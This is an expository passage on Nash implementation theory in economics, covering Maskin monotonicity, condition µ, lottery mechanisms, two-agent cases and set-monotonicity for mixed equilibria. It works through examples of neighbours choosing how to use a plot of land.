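*Compellingness in Nash Implementation* does without payments under an additional condition on the function and the environment. Its finite mechanism may have unwanted mixed equilibria, but their outcomes are strictly worse for the agents than the one the planner wants. This idea is harder to apply to a correspondence, which has no single outcome to use for the comparison.

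### Why the proof changes for a set

Chen and colleagues also cover correspondences that accept finitely many outcomes at each state. With at least three agents, some finite mechanism implements such a correspondence in mixed Nash equilibrium exactly when the correspondence is Maskin monotonic. In that mechanism, every accepted outcome comes from a pure equilibrium. The result does not require no-veto power, because an agent who can always receive more money has no favourite outcome.

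Each agent now also names an outcome that is F-optimal in the state they report. If all agents, or all but one, name the same outcome, that becomes the *effective outcome*. Otherwise, agent 1's choice does. With this rule, truthful agents no longer risk ending up in the integer game. If Ana is agent 1 and the four neighbours split two against two at θ, the official builds the orchard, which is Ana's choice. No payments follow, and neither Ben nor Dan can change the result alone. Splits like this favour agent 1, but any outcome that everyone names remains an equilibrium.

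An objection must now concern both a state and an outcome, which creates a gap in step 3 of the proof. Suppose three agents have these utilities, and the planner accepts the Pareto optimal outcomes.

| | a | b | c | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, both states | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Agents 2 and 3, true state | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | b, c |
| Agents 2 and 3, reported state | 2 | 0 | 1 | a, b, c |

All three agents report the same false state and randomize between naming a and naming b. Agents 2 and 3 can object to a, because in the true state they prefer c to a. Nobody can object to b, because no outcome has risen relative to b in any agent's ranking. A social choice function assigns only one outcome to each state, so a false state that everyone reports is either always open to objection or never. Here objections occur only some of the time, so the lotteries no longer force everyone to tell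 the truth.

Chen and colleagues solve this problem by fining an agent who names an effective outcome that someone else objects to, which makes naming b better than naming a.

An agent can also object to their own outcome by naming a state that conflicts with their self-report. The planner handles this without a fine, by choosing the outcomes that follow objections so that no agent is ever indifferent between one of them and an accepted outcome. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, agents must be indifferent between the messages they use, so an agent either always objects to their own outcome or never does. If they always object, the lotteries are always in play, and step 3 works again.

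This argument fails in a correlated equilibrium, where an agent's beliefs about what the others will do may depend on the message the agent receives from the shared random source. The agent need not be indifferent between messages sent under different beliefs. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* therefore adds a bet. Each agent states, for every other agent, the probability c that the other agent will object to their own outcome. The bettor loses 2(1 − c)² if the other agent objects and 2c² if not, so the expected loss is smallest when the bettor states the probability they believe.

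If Ana thinks that Ben may object to his own outcome, she bets a positive probability. She pays a small fine if he does object and her description of his preferences differs from his self-report. The lotteries make his self-report truthful when he objects, so she describes him truthfully. Ben pays a large fine if anyone who made a positive bet describes his preferences differently from how he describes them in his own state report. He therefore does better to describe himself truthfully in that report too. He then has nothing to object to, and in equilibrium all bets are zero.

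With at least three agents, these additions make Maskin monotonicity sufficient as well as necessary. The theorem refers to a finite mechanism, but the construction lets agents bet any number from 0 to 1, so it has infinitely many messages. If agents could choose only from a finite list of bets, the argument as written would fail, because an agent might round a very small probability down to zero.

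Correlated equilibrium is another way to address the coordination problem. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if players of a finite game repeatedly shift towards the messages they regret not having sent, their long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. If every message profile in every such equilibrium leads to an accepted outcome, the agents do not have to agree on one member of F(θ).

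*Correlated equilibrium implementation* tests this kind of learning in a simulated trade between a buyer and a seller. Play settled on truthful reports after about 200 rounds, compared with 2,500 or more under the mechanism of Chen and colleagues. The simulation has only two agents and one acceptable trade in each state, so it does not show how quickly a larger group would learn when several outcomes are acceptable.

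## Checking the exact conditions when the simple theorem does not apply

Every implementable rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity, but some implementable rules violate no-veto power. A planner whose rule is monotonic but violates no-veto power therefore doesn't yet know whether any mechanism implements it.

Suppose the neighbours may leave the plot empty, and the official accepts every option that no neighbour likes less than the empty plot. This individually rational rule violates no-veto power, because Ben can block a car park that Ana and Carla both rank first. The canonical mechanism still implements it. Suppose Ana and Carla announce θ and x, Ben dissents, and the result is an equilibrium with outcome y. Since the official accepts x at θ, Ben does not prefer the empty plot to x at θ, so the mechanism would have given him the empty plot if he had asked for it. He must therefore like y at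 least as much as the empty plot in the true state. Ana and Carla could each have obtained any option by starting the integer game and winning it, so both must rank y first. Nobody prefers the empty plot to y, so the official accepts y. In an equilibrium of the integer game everyone ranks the outcome first, so the official accepts that outcome too.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) gives the example of a parimutuel betting market, where the winners share the stakes and the equilibrium prices combine the bettors' beliefs into a single set of probabilities. When bettors have logarithmic utility, these prices violate no-veto power but are still Nash equilibrium outcomes.

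### Options that a dissenter must not have

The empty plot protects the individually rational rule from bad equilibria. Other rules lack this protection, so a dissenter's options can create a bad equilibrium. Maskin and Sjöström discuss such a rule. In terms of the plot, the official accepts whichever of the orchard and the playground a majority prefers, and also accepts the car park if all three neighbours rank it first. At θ she accepts only the orchard.

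The canonical mechanism then has the unwanted equilibrium described earlier. Ana and Carla announce θ and the orchard, and Ben names the car park. In the true state, Ana and Carla rank the car park first and Ben ranks it second. The official builds the car park, although her rule does not allow it.

Maskin and Sjöström call the car park an *awkward* outcome for Ben. In general, an outcome y in L_i(x, θ) is awkward for agent i if there is a state θ′ where F does not select y, even though i likes nothing in L_i(x, θ) better than y and all the other agents rank y first. A mechanism that implements F cannot let agent i replace x with y, because y would then be an equilibrium outcome at θ′.

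The official can solve the problem by ignoring Ben when he asks for the car park. This does no harm, because if the orchard loses its majority, Ana or Carla has come to prefer the playground, and either of them can still ask for it.

Sometimes, however, the planner needs the awkward outcome. Suppose all strict rankings are possible, and the official accepts the orchard or the playground only if Ana ranks it first. She accepts the car park whenever it is efficient and Ana does not rank it last. This rule is Maskin monotonic because, if an outcome falls in nobody's ranking, it stays efficient, stays first if Ana ranked it first, and does not become her last choice. Consider three states.

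| State | Ana's ranking | Ben and Carla's ranking | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | playground, car park, orchard | car park, orchard, playground | playground, car park |
| 2 | playground, orchard, car park | car park, orchard, playground | playground |
| 3 | playground, orchard, car park | orchard, car park, playground | playground |

No mechanism without lotteries fully implements the rule:

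1. In state 1 some equilibrium must lead to the car park. Ana cannot reach the playground from it, because she would deviate.
2. In state 2 the official rejects the car park, so somebody must want to leave this equilibrium. Ben and Carla already have their favourite. Ana must therefore have a message that replaces the car park with the orchard.
3. In state 3, suppose Ana sends that message while Ben and Carla play as before. The orchard is Ben and Carla's favourite, and Ana can reach nothing better. This is an equilibrium, but the official rejects the orchard.

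The extra outcome in state 1 prevents implementation. If the official accepted only Ana's first choice, the rule would be a dictatorship, and the official could implement it by asking Ana. When all strict rankings are possible, a monotonic function that takes at least three values is always implementable, because it is a dictatorship over the outcomes it ever chooses.

### Condition µ

Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, found the condition that separates the two cases for three or more agents. They call it condition µ. Call an outcome *best* for an agent in a set if it belongs to the set and the agent likes nothing in the set better. As Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, restate the condition, F satisfies µ if the planner can find two things:

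- a set B that contains every outcome F accepts at any state;
- for each state θ, each x in F(θ) and each agent i, a set C_i(x, θ) inside B in which x is best for i at θ.

At every state θ′ these sets must satisfy three clauses.

- (i) If x is best for every agent i in C_i(x, θ) at θ′, then x ∈ F(θ′).
- (ii) If y is best for some agent i in C_i(x, θ) at θ′, and best in B for all the others, then y ∈ F(θ′).
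- (iii) If y is best in B for every agent at θ′, then y ∈ F(θ′).

To see why an implementable rule F satisfies µ, take any mechanism that implements it. Let B be the set of outcomes the mechanism can produce. For an equilibrium at θ that produces x, let C_i(x, θ) be the set of outcomes agent i can reach by changing only their own message. Each clause of µ then describes a message profile that is an equilibrium at θ′, so its outcome must be in F(θ′).

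The converse uses the canonical mechanism with two changes. Agents may name only outcomes in B, and a dissenter i gets the outcome they ask for only if it belongs to C_i(x, θ). Each clause then covers the equilibria under one rule of the mechanism.

| Clause | Equilibria it covers | Condition it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | everyone agrees | Maskin monotonicity, which is weaker |
| (ii) | one agent dissents | no-veto power, which is stronger |
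| (iii) | agents play the integer game | unanimity, which is stronger |

Clause (iii) only requires F to accept a unanimous favourite among the outcomes in B, so an official who refuses a car park on principle can leave it out of the mechanism.

Clause (i) is easier to satisfy when the sets are large, because agents then have more ways to object to an outcome that the planner no longer wants. Clause (ii) limits their size. Under the rule that favours Ana, clause (i) requires the orchard to be in her set so that she can object in state 2, but clause (ii) excludes it because of state 3.

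A set-valued rule takes more work to check, since the orchard and the playground each need their own sets C_i at a state where the official accepts both. With three or more agents, the planner can choose the orchard's sets independently of the playground's, provided all these sets lie in the same B.

### Finding the sets

Condition µ requires suitable sets to exist but gives no method for finding them. Sjöström (1991), in *On the necessary and sufficient conditions for Nash implementation*, supplied a method that starts with the largest conceivable sets and removes outcomes that no implementing mechanism could contain.

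1. Start with all outcomes. Remove any outcome that is best for everyone among those that remain, at some state where F rejects it. Repeat until there is nothing to remove, and call the remaining set B*.
2. For each accepted outcome x at θ and each agent i, start with the members of B* that i finds no better than x at θ. Remove any y that F rejects at some state where y is best for i in the current set and best in B* for all the others. Repeat until there is nothing to remove.
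3. Check that x is still in each of its sets, and then test clause (i) for every state θ′.

Step 2 must be repeated because one removal can make another necessary. Suppose Ben can replace the orchard with the playground or the car park, and the planner removes the playground from his options. In some other state, Ben ranks the playground first, the car park second and the orchard third. Ana and Carla rank the car park first, but the rule rejects it. If Ben could still choose the playground, he would switch to it from the car park. Without that option, he would keep the car park, so the planner must remove the car park as well.

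A mechanism that implements F cannot let agent i reach an outcome that the procedure removes, because that outcome would then be an equilibrium outcome at a state where F rejects it. The attainable sets of any such mechanism therefore lie inside the sets that remain at the end. If clause (i) fails for the remaining sets, it also fails for any smaller sets, so F is not implementable. If clause (i) holds, the other two clauses also hold, because the procedure has removed every violation of them.

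Korpela (2010), in *Nash implementation theory*, combines Moore and Repullo's characterization with the idea behind this procedure in a single condition that generalizes monotonicity.

Maskin and Sjöström show that one round of removals is enough when there are at least three agents and every combination of strict rankings is possible. The planner deletes the awkward outcomes from each lower contour set once, then repeats the monotonicity test on the outcomes that remain. They call this test *strong monotonicity*.

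Many voting rules do not need even this. A rule is *neutral* if it treats all outcomes alike, so that exchanging two outcomes in everyone's ranking exchanges them in the accepted set. Maskin and Sjöström credit Moulin with the result that, with at least three agents and all strict rankings possible, a neutral rule is implementable exactly when it is Maskin monotonic. This holds because a neutral monotonic rule has no awkward outcomes. Suppose y looks awkward for agent i in L_i(x, θ) because of a state θ′. If we exchange x and y in everyone's ranking at θ′, x has fallen for nobody compared with θ, so by monotonicity the rule accepts x in the new state. By neutrality it accepts y at θ′, so y is not awkward. Neither of the troublesome rules above is neutral, because both treat the car park differently from the other two uses.

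### Essential outcomes

Danilov (1992), in *Implementation via Nash Equilibria*, approaches the same problem from the other side. Sjöström's procedure removes outcomes that would cause harm, while Danilov keeps only outcomes that the rule itself supports. An outcome y is *essential* for agent i in L_i(x, θ) if F accepts y at some state θ″ where

L_i(y, θ″) ⊆ L_i(x, θ).

F is *essentially monotonic* if it accepts x at θ′ whenever it accepts x at θ and, at θ′, no agent i prefers any of their essential outcomes in L_i(x, θ) to x. If there are at least three agents and every combination of strict rankings is possible, F is implementable exactly when it is essentially monotonic.

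In the example that favours Ana, her lower contour set of the car park in state 1 is {car park, orchard}. The rule accepts the orchard only when Ana ranks it first. Her lower contour set of the orchard then contains all three uses, so it is not a subset of {car park, orchard}, and the orchard is not essential. Without the orchard, Ana has no objection to the car park in state 2, so the rule fails the condition.

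The two approaches agree on this domain because an outcome in the lower contour set is essential exactly when it is not awkward. If y is essential, then in any state that could make it awkward, y has not fallen in anyone's ranking compared with a state where F accepts it, so monotonicity requires F to accept it there too. If y is not awkward, F must accept it in the state where i's lower contour set of y is exactly L_i(x, θ) and everyone else ranks y first, which makes y essential.

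The second half of this argument works only if a particular state is possible. Yamato's *On Nash implementation of social choice correspondences* (1992) extended the theorem to other domains. According to Maskin and Sjöström, essential monotonicity is sufficient on any domain with at least three agents, but necessary only if the domain is large enough.

The energy authority's rule shows that an implementable rule can fail Danilov's test. If we add a third consumer who has no say and always ranks oil first, the two-by-two table still implements the rule over the three states, using nuclear power to break the oil equilibrium when the state changes from 1 to 2. But the authority never accepts nuclear power in any state, so nuclear power is never essential. Without it, nobody has an objection to oil in state 2, so the rule fails the test. A planner with few possible states should therefore treat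 a pass as proof that her rule is implementable, but go on to Sjöström's procedure after a failure.

### Lotteries that never occur in equilibrium

A planner who can use lotteries may not need to check these conditions. In a bad equilibrium with one dissenter, the other agents do not object because they are getting their favourite outcome. If the dissenter's request succeeds only with a small probability, the other agents no longer get that outcome for certain.

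*Nash implementation with lottery mechanisms* (Bochet 2006) changes the canonical mechanism. If all agents but one announce the state θ and the outcome x, and the dissenter asks for an outcome y in their lower contour set of x at θ, the planner implements y with a small fixed probability ε and x otherwise.

The rule that favours Ana, which no mechanism without lotteries can implement, shows the effect. Suppose everyone announces state 1 and the car park. In state 2 Ana prefers the orchard to the car park, so she gains by asking for it, and the unwanted equilibrium disappears. In state 3 the orchard is Ben and Carla's favourite, but after Ana's request they will most likely get the car park. Each of them would rather start the integer game, which makes the orchard far more likely, so the bad equilibrium from step 3 disappears too.

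Bochet also changes the integer game. Each agent names a first and a second outcome. If the winner's integer is n, the planner carries out the second outcome with probability 1/(1 + n) and the first otherwise. A larger integer always makes the winner's first outcome more likely, so the game has no equilibrium, even if everyone agrees on the best outcome. The rule therefore does not need to satisfy unanimity.

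With at least three agents, Bochet proves that a correspondence is implementable by such a mechanism exactly when it is Maskin monotonic. The theorem makes two assumptions about preferences:

- nobody is indifferent between two different outcomes;
- an agent who compares two lotteries prefers the one that shifts probability towards outcomes they like better.

The second assumption is weaker than expected utility. Maskin monotonicity remains necessary because Bochet requires the equilibria to depend only on how agents rank the outcomes themselves and allows no lottery in equilibrium.

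Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, reach the same equivalence for three or more agents. They show that either lotteries or arbitrary awards are enough to obtain it, and that neither occurs in equilibrium. Bochet reports that Benoît and Ok's lottery result covers unanimous rules under a weaker restriction on preferences. Xiong (2022), in *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, does not restrict how agents rank the outcomes, but assumes expected utility.

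Indifference causes difficulty because, if everyone ranks both x and y first, nobody objects to a lottery between them. Bochet rules this out by assuming that whenever all agents, or all but one, rank an outcome first, at least two agents have it as their only favourite.

The assumption is less useful when each agent cares only about their own share of the outcome. In one of Bochet's examples, four people each own an object and the planner accepts any exchange that leaves nobody worse off. At one state, persons 1 and 2 like their own objects best, while persons 3 and 4 each rank their own object and the other's as tied for first. The mechanism has an equilibrium in which a lottery determines whether persons 3 and 4 exchange objects. Bochet counts this as a failure and restricts the lotteries further to remove it. The failure matters little to a planner with a set-valued rule, since she accepts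 both allocations and the lottery always produces one of them.

These mechanisms still rely on an integer game with no largest number, so Jackson's objection to unbounded mechanisms applies to them. Bochet does not claim that better-behaved mechanisms could achieve the same result. The equivalence shows which rules some mechanism can implement, but a planner whose rule satisfies condition µ may still prefer a mechanism without lotteries.

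### Two agents

With two agents, neither can be identified as the dissenter, so every pair of conflicting reports needs an outcome that would not reward either agent for lying.

Suppose a mechanism fully implements F for agents 1 and 2. At θ, where F accepts x, some equilibrium (m₁, m₂) leads to x. At φ, where F accepts y, some equilibrium (m₁′, m₂′) leads to y. Let e be the outcome when agent 1 plays m₁ and agent 2 plays m₂′.

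- At φ, agent 1 could deviate from m₁′ to m₁ and get e, so agent 1 must find e no better than y at φ.
- At θ, agent 2 could deviate from m₂ to m₂′ and get e, so agent 2 must find e no better than x at θ.

The planner therefore needs an outcome

e ∈ L₁(y, φ) ∩ L₂(x, θ)

for every two accepted pairs (x, θ) and (y, φ).

Moore and Repullo's condition for two agents, µ2, consists of condition µ and a stricter form of this requirement. The outcome e must lie in both C₁(y, φ) and C₂(x, θ). If, at some state, e is best for agent 1 in C₁(y, φ) and best for agent 2 in C₂(x, θ), then F must include e at that state, because the mismatched messages are then an equilibrium. Dutta and Sen (1991) independently found an equivalent characterization in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation*.

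*Two-agent Nash implementation* (Wu, 2010) sets out Moore and Repullo's mechanism in full. Each agent reports a state, an outcome that F accepts in that state, another outcome from B that they would like, and an integer that may be zero. The mechanism uses the outcome e when the reports conflict.

1. If the agents announce the same state and accepted outcome, the planner carries out that outcome.
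2. If they differ and both integers are zero, she carries out the outcome e for this pair of reports.
3. If they differ and only one agent names a positive integer, that agent gets the outcome they would like, provided it belongs to their set C for the other agent's report. Otherwise she carries out e.
4. If they differ and both integers are positive, the agent with the larger integer gets the outcome they would like, and agent 1 wins ties.

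### Two accepted outcomes in the same state

For a social choice function, the requirement on e matters only between different states. Within one state the function accepts a single outcome x, and e = x satisfies it. For a correspondence, the requirement also matters within a single state, because the two agents may play their parts in different good equilibria.

Suppose F(θ) = {a, b}, agent 1 prefers a to b, and agent 2 prefers b to a. If agent 1 plays the message for a and agent 2 the message for b, the outcome e must satisfy

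e ∈ L₁(b, θ) ∩ L₂(a, θ).

Suppose agent 1 prefers a to b and agent 2 prefers b to a. If each plays the message for the outcome they prefer, the result must be no better than b for agent 1, which rules out a, and no better than a for agent 2, which rules out b. So there must be a third outcome that meets both requirements. If each instead plays the message for the outcome the other prefers, the result can be either a or b.

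In state 3 of the energy authority's table, the third outcome is coal, which Alice likes less than gas and Bob likes less than oil. If oil and gas were the only sources, no mechanism could make both of them equilibrium outcomes in state 3. A function that picked oil there would not face this obstacle within the state.

Even a third outcome may not be enough. Suppose Ana and Ben decide without Carla. Ana ranks the uses orchard, playground, car park, and Ben ranks them playground, car park, orchard. The orchard and the playground are both efficient. If Ana insists on the orchard and Ben on the playground, the result must be no better for Ana than the playground, which leaves the playground and the car park. It must also be no better for Ben than the orchard, which leaves only the orchard. No use satisfies both requirements, so no mechanism without lotteries or payments fully implements the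 weak Pareto correspondence for two agents when this state is possible.

This argument involves only one state, so the official could know both rankings and still be unable to design a game in which the orchard and the playground are both equilibrium outcomes. The difficulty comes from leaving the choice to Ana and Ben, since she could order either use herself. With Carla present, the official can tell from a two-to-one split which one to build, without needing a third outcome.

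### Efficient rules for two agents

Even if the official gives up on offering every efficient use, any weakly Pareto optimal rule that she can implement for two people is a dictatorship if all strict rankings are possible. This follows from the two-person theorem proved earlier for acceptable game forms.

A third agent is enough to avoid the theorem. Savva and colleagues mention the *king-maker* rule, in which one agent designates another as the decision-maker. Suppose Ana designates Ben or Carla, Ben and Carla each name a use, and the official builds the use that the designated neighbour named. With strict rankings, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly Ben's favourite and Carla's favourite. In equilibrium the designated neighbour names their own favourite, and if the other names the same use, Ana gains nothing by switching. Every equilibrium outcome is somebody's first choice and therefore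 efficient, and the mechanism needs no integers. With two agents, Ana could designate only Ben.

With two agents, efficient, non-dictatorial correspondences can also be implementable if fewer preferences are possible. Dutta and Sen use their characterization to find restrictions that allow this. Danilov finds that essential monotonicity is not enough for implementation with two agents, and that the correspondence must also be close to an individually rational one.

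Trade is the most useful case, because the planner can threaten to leave both people with nothing. Maskin and Sjöström give a mechanism for two people who always want more of every good. It implements any Maskin monotonic rule that always gives both of them something. For example, if Ana and Ben are dividing apples and bread, each announces a state and an allocation that gives both of them something.

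- If their announcements are identical and the rule accepts the allocation at that state, the planner carries it out.
- If they agree about Ben's preferences but disagree about Ana's, Ana gets the bundle she proposed for herself, provided that she would like it no better than the bundle Ben proposed for her, judging by the preferences he attributes to her. Ben gets nothing.
- The same applies with the names exchanged if they disagree only about Ben's preferences.
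- In every other case both get nothing.

The planner still cannot tell who is lying, but she can tell whose preferences are in dispute, and she lets that person object. If Ana and Ben both report the true state but each names their own favorite accepted allocation, neither gets anything. Giving both of them nothing is the third outcome that a set-valued rule needs, and it is always available here.

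The threat works only if the planner can carry it out. Once Ana and Ben have disagreed over two good allocations, both would gain by agreeing on either one. If they expect to renegotiate, they have less to lose by insisting on their favourites than the planner intended. Maskin and Sjöström note that renegotiation can make implementation much harder with two agents.

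## Counting mixed equilibria

Maskin monotonicity is necessary because full implementation, as defined so far, requires a separate pure equilibrium for every accepted outcome. Mezzetti and Renou drop this requirement. In their definition, a mechanism implements F in *mixed Nash equilibrium* if two conditions hold at every state θ:

- for each x in F(θ), some equilibrium, pure or mixed, leads to x with positive probability;
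- every outcome that has positive probability in any equilibrium belongs to F(θ).

The second condition is stricter than before, because an unwanted mixed equilibrium now counts as a failure. The first is weaker, because a single mixed equilibrium can produce several accepted outcomes. The planner may also use lotteries, but those that occur in equilibrium must contain only accepted outcomes. Both conditions must hold for all utilities that fit the agents' rankings, so the planner doesn't need to know how the agents feel about risk.

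### One equilibrium for four outcomes

One rule for two agents failed Maskin's test because it accepts outcome b at θ′, where both agents rank b last, but not at θ. At θ, agent 1 ranks the outcomes b, a, c, d from best to worst, agent 2 ranks them c, a, b, d, and the planner accepts only a. At θ′, agent 1 ranks them a, d, c, b, agent 2 ranks them c, d, a, b, and the planner accepts all four. Mezzetti and Renou implement this rule with a small game.

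| | Agent 2: Left | Agent 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Top** | a | b |
| **Agent 1: Bottom** | d | c |

At θ, agent 1 prefers a to d and b to c, so Top is better whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 prefers a to b and responds with Left. The only equilibrium, pure or mixed, leads to a.

At θ′, Top and Left form a pure equilibrium with outcome a, and Bottom and Right form one with outcome c. There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose each agent's utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. If agent 2 plays Left with probability q, agent 1 expects 3q from Top and 2q + (1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/2. If agent 1 plays Top with probability p, agent 2 expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 3(1 − p) from Right, which are equal when p = 1/2. Each of the four outcomes then occurs with probability 1/4. Other utilities change these probabilities, but all four remain positive.

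Any mechanism with an equilibrium at θ′ that yields b for certain also has that equilibrium at θ. In the mixed equilibrium, however, b is only one of four possible outcomes, along with a, c and d. When the state changes to θ, d drops from second to last in agent 1's ranking, and agent 1 no longer has any reason to play Bottom. The equilibrium therefore disappears, and b is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

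### Set-monotonicity

The example suggests a test that treats F(θ) as a whole. Write SL_i(x, θ) for the strict lower contour set. F is *set-monotonic* if F(θ) ⊆ F(θ′) whenever, for each agent i, at least one of these conditions holds:

1. At θ′, agent i likes no outcome better than any member of F(θ).
2. For every x in F(θ), L_i(x, θ) ⊆ L_i(x, θ′) and SL_i(x, θ) ⊆ SL_i(x, θ′).

An outcome x *loses ground* for an agent if another outcome overtakes it, or draws level after being worse. If the planner drops some member of F(θ) at θ′, set-monotonicity requires that at least one member of F(θ), not necessarily the dropped one, lose ground for an agent who does not have all of F(θ) among their favourites at θ′. Maskin's condition requires that another outcome overtake the dropped outcome itself, and drawing level is not enough.

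This is the published article's definition, as restated in *Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025). Mezzetti and Renou's 2010 draft has two slightly different conditions, called "weak" and "weak*" set-monotonicity.

If a mechanism implements a rule in mixed equilibrium, the rule is set-monotonic. To prove this, suppose that condition 1 or 2 holds for each agent, and take any x in F(θ).

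1. At θ, some equilibrium gives x positive probability, and all its outcomes belong to F(θ).
2. At θ′, an agent who satisfies condition 1 gets a favourite outcome for certain in this equilibrium, so that agent has no reason to deviate.
3. For an agent who satisfies condition 2, choose utilities at θ′ that are the same as before for the members of F(θ) and no higher than before for any other outcome. Such utilities exist because no outcome has overtaken a member of F(θ) or drawn level with it. The equilibrium is then worth as much as before to this agent, and no deviation is worth more.
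4. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium at θ′ for some utilities that fit the rankings, so x belongs to F(θ′).

The argument also applies to mechanisms without lotteries. But step 3 relies on being free to choose the agents' utilities, so a planner who knows them can sometimes implement more rules. In one of Mezzetti and Renou's examples, agent 1 prefers d to a and a to b at both states. Agent 1's utility is 1 for a and −1 for b at both states, but its utility for d rises from 2 at the first state to 5 at the second. An even chance of d or b is therefore worth 0.5 at the first state and 2 at the second, so agent 1 will give up a for it only at the second. A mechanism can use this to drop a at the second state, although a has not fallen relative to any other outcome in any agent's ranking.

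### A mechanism that draws from the accepted set

Mezzetti and Renou prove that set-monotonicity and no-veto power are together sufficient for mixed implementation when there are at least three agents. Their draft uses a modified version of the canonical mechanism, in which each agent announces a state, an outcome, an integer, and a list of replacements for accepted outcomes.

- If all the announcements agree on θ, the planner draws a member of F(θ), each with equal probability.
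- If one agent dissents, the planner still draws a member x of F(θ). The dissenter may have named a replacement y for x. If the dissenter finds y no better than x at θ, the planner switches to y with a fixed probability. If y is worse than x at θ, she also adds a sweetener, a small chance that the dissenter gets the outcome they announced.
- In all other cases, the agent with the highest integer chooses the outcome.

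In the voting cycle among the three neighbours, Ana ranks the orchard first, the playground second and the car park third. Suppose the official accepts all three uses, but only the car park if Ana moves it above the playground and so makes it the Condorcet winner. This rule fails Maskin's test because it drops the orchard, which hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking.

Under the new mechanism, if all three neighbours report the cycle, the official picks one of the three uses at random. If Ana has actually moved the car park up in her ranking, she gains by naming it as a replacement for the playground. The official allows this because, in the reported state, Ana likes the car park less than the playground. The false report is not an equilibrium, so it no longer produces the orchard or the playground as an equilibrium outcome.

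The general proof has the same structure as Maskin's. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium because no replacement helps a dissenter if the sweetener is small enough. If everyone reports a false state θ and nobody wants to dissent, set-monotonicity implies that every member of F(θ) is acceptable at the true state. In the other two cases, no-veto power makes every equilibrium outcome acceptable.

The argument needs one more step to cover mixed equilibria. An agent who faces random messages can keep the same state report but name an integer that almost certainly exceeds everyone else's. This raises the agent's payoff wherever the agent could have profited from dissenting or winning the integer game, and lowers the agent's expected payoff by almost nothing elsewhere. The argument therefore applies to every combination of messages that occurs in a mixed equilibrium.

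The draft uses one fixed sweetener, so it has to assume that agents are never too close to indifference. The published theorem covers all utilities consistent with the rankings.

### Rules that pass and rules that still fail

The strong Pareto correspondence is not Maskin monotonic when agents may be indifferent, but it is set-monotonic if every agent always has a single favourite outcome. In Mezzetti and Renou's example, only agent 2's preferences change.

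| | Ranking at θ | Ranking at θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | d, b, c, a | d, b, c, a |
| Agent 2 | d, a, b, c | d, then a and b tied, c |
| Agent 3 | b, a, c, d | b, a, c, d |
| Pareto optimal | a, b, d | b, d |

At θ′, agent 2 is indifferent between a and b and the others prefer b, so the rule drops a. No outcome has moved above a, but b has risen to tie with it in agent 2's ranking.

The sweetener, a small chance of d, gives agent 2 a reason to dissent at θ′, where agent 2 is indifferent between a and b. Suppose agent 2 can replace a with a lottery that gives b with probability 0.9 and d with probability 0.1. At θ, agent 2's utilities are 3 for d, 2 for a and 1 for b, so the lottery is worth 1.2, less than a. At θ′, b's utility rises to 2 and the others stay the same, so the lottery is worth 2.1, more than a.

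The same reasoning works in general. If x is Pareto optimal at θ, but y makes someone better off than x and nobody worse off at θ′, then y must have overtaken or drawn level with x in at least one agent's ranking. That agent cannot have x as a unique favourite at θ′, because y is at least as good.

The rule can fail when agents may have more than one favourite outcome. The strong Pareto correspondence fails here in the same two-outcome example in which it failed Maskin's test. Agent 1 becomes indifferent between the only two outcomes, so neither gives agent 1 a reason to dissent, and agent 2's preferences haven't changed.

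The strong core passes under the same assumption, by the same argument applied to any group that could object. It can violate no-veto power, but Mezzetti and Renou show that when each person has a single favourite outcome, the rule only has to accept an outcome that is everybody's favourite.

The top cycle, which gives the results described for the three neighbours, passes when preferences are strict. If no member of the set loses ground between θ and θ′, every member still beats every outsider, so the new top cycle lies inside the old one. If it were smaller, its members would beat all the dropped outcomes at θ′. Since the dropped outcomes have not lost ground, the same majorities would already have existed at θ. The smaller set would then have been the top cycle at θ too, a contradiction.

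Chopra and colleagues add a rule for choosing a location, such as the bus stop in the earlier example. The rule accepts the median favourite and the spots on either side of it, so that the median neighbour does not always decide the outcome. Suppose there are seven spots and five neighbours with favourites 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The rule accepts 4, 5 and 6. If the median neighbour, who ranks the spots 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 2, 1, moves 4 ahead of 5, the rule accepts 3, 4 and 5 instead. The rule fails Maskin's test because it drops 6, which has not fallen in anyone's ranking. But 5 has fallen behind 4, and for mixed implementation this is enough to justify the change.

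The plurality rule still fails. In the seven-voter example, it selects only a in the first state and only b in the second, although a has not lost ground for any voter. Since a is the only outcome accepted in the first state, no other accepted outcome can lose ground in its place. The Borda rule fails for the same reason.

The Kramer rule, which scores each outcome by the largest number of voters who prefer it to some other outcome, can also stop choosing an outcome that has lost ground with no voter. Suppose a wins, and preferences then change without a falling relative to any other outcome for any voter. Even if four of five voters now rank a first, b can win with a score of five if all the voters prefer it to c.

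When preferences are strict, set-monotonicity and Maskin monotonicity coincide for every social choice function. Counting mixed equilibria therefore does not help a planner who breaks ties in advance avoid the dictatorship theorem. Mezzetti and Renou find that a function must still be constant if agents may have any preferences, including indifference.

### Six definitions, three results

Mezzetti and Renou change both which equilibria count and what it means to implement a set. Xiong separates these changes by comparing six definitions. All six require every outcome of every mixed equilibrium to be acceptable, but they differ in what else they require of the equilibria.

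| Definition | Requirement | Must pure equilibria be enough to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | each accepted outcome has positive probability in some equilibrium | no |
| B | the same as A | yes |
| C | each accepted outcome is the certain outcome of some equilibrium | no |
| D | the same as C | yes |
| E | the same as C, and no equilibrium has a random outcome | no |
| F | the same as E | yes |

Mezzetti and Renou use definition A, and Maskin's 1999 article uses D. Suppose the official accepts either the orchard or the playground. A mechanism whose only equilibrium is a coin toss between them can satisfy A and B. If the mechanism also has an equilibrium that always selects the orchard and another that always selects the playground, it can satisfy C and D. A mechanism with the coin-toss equilibrium cannot satisfy E or F.

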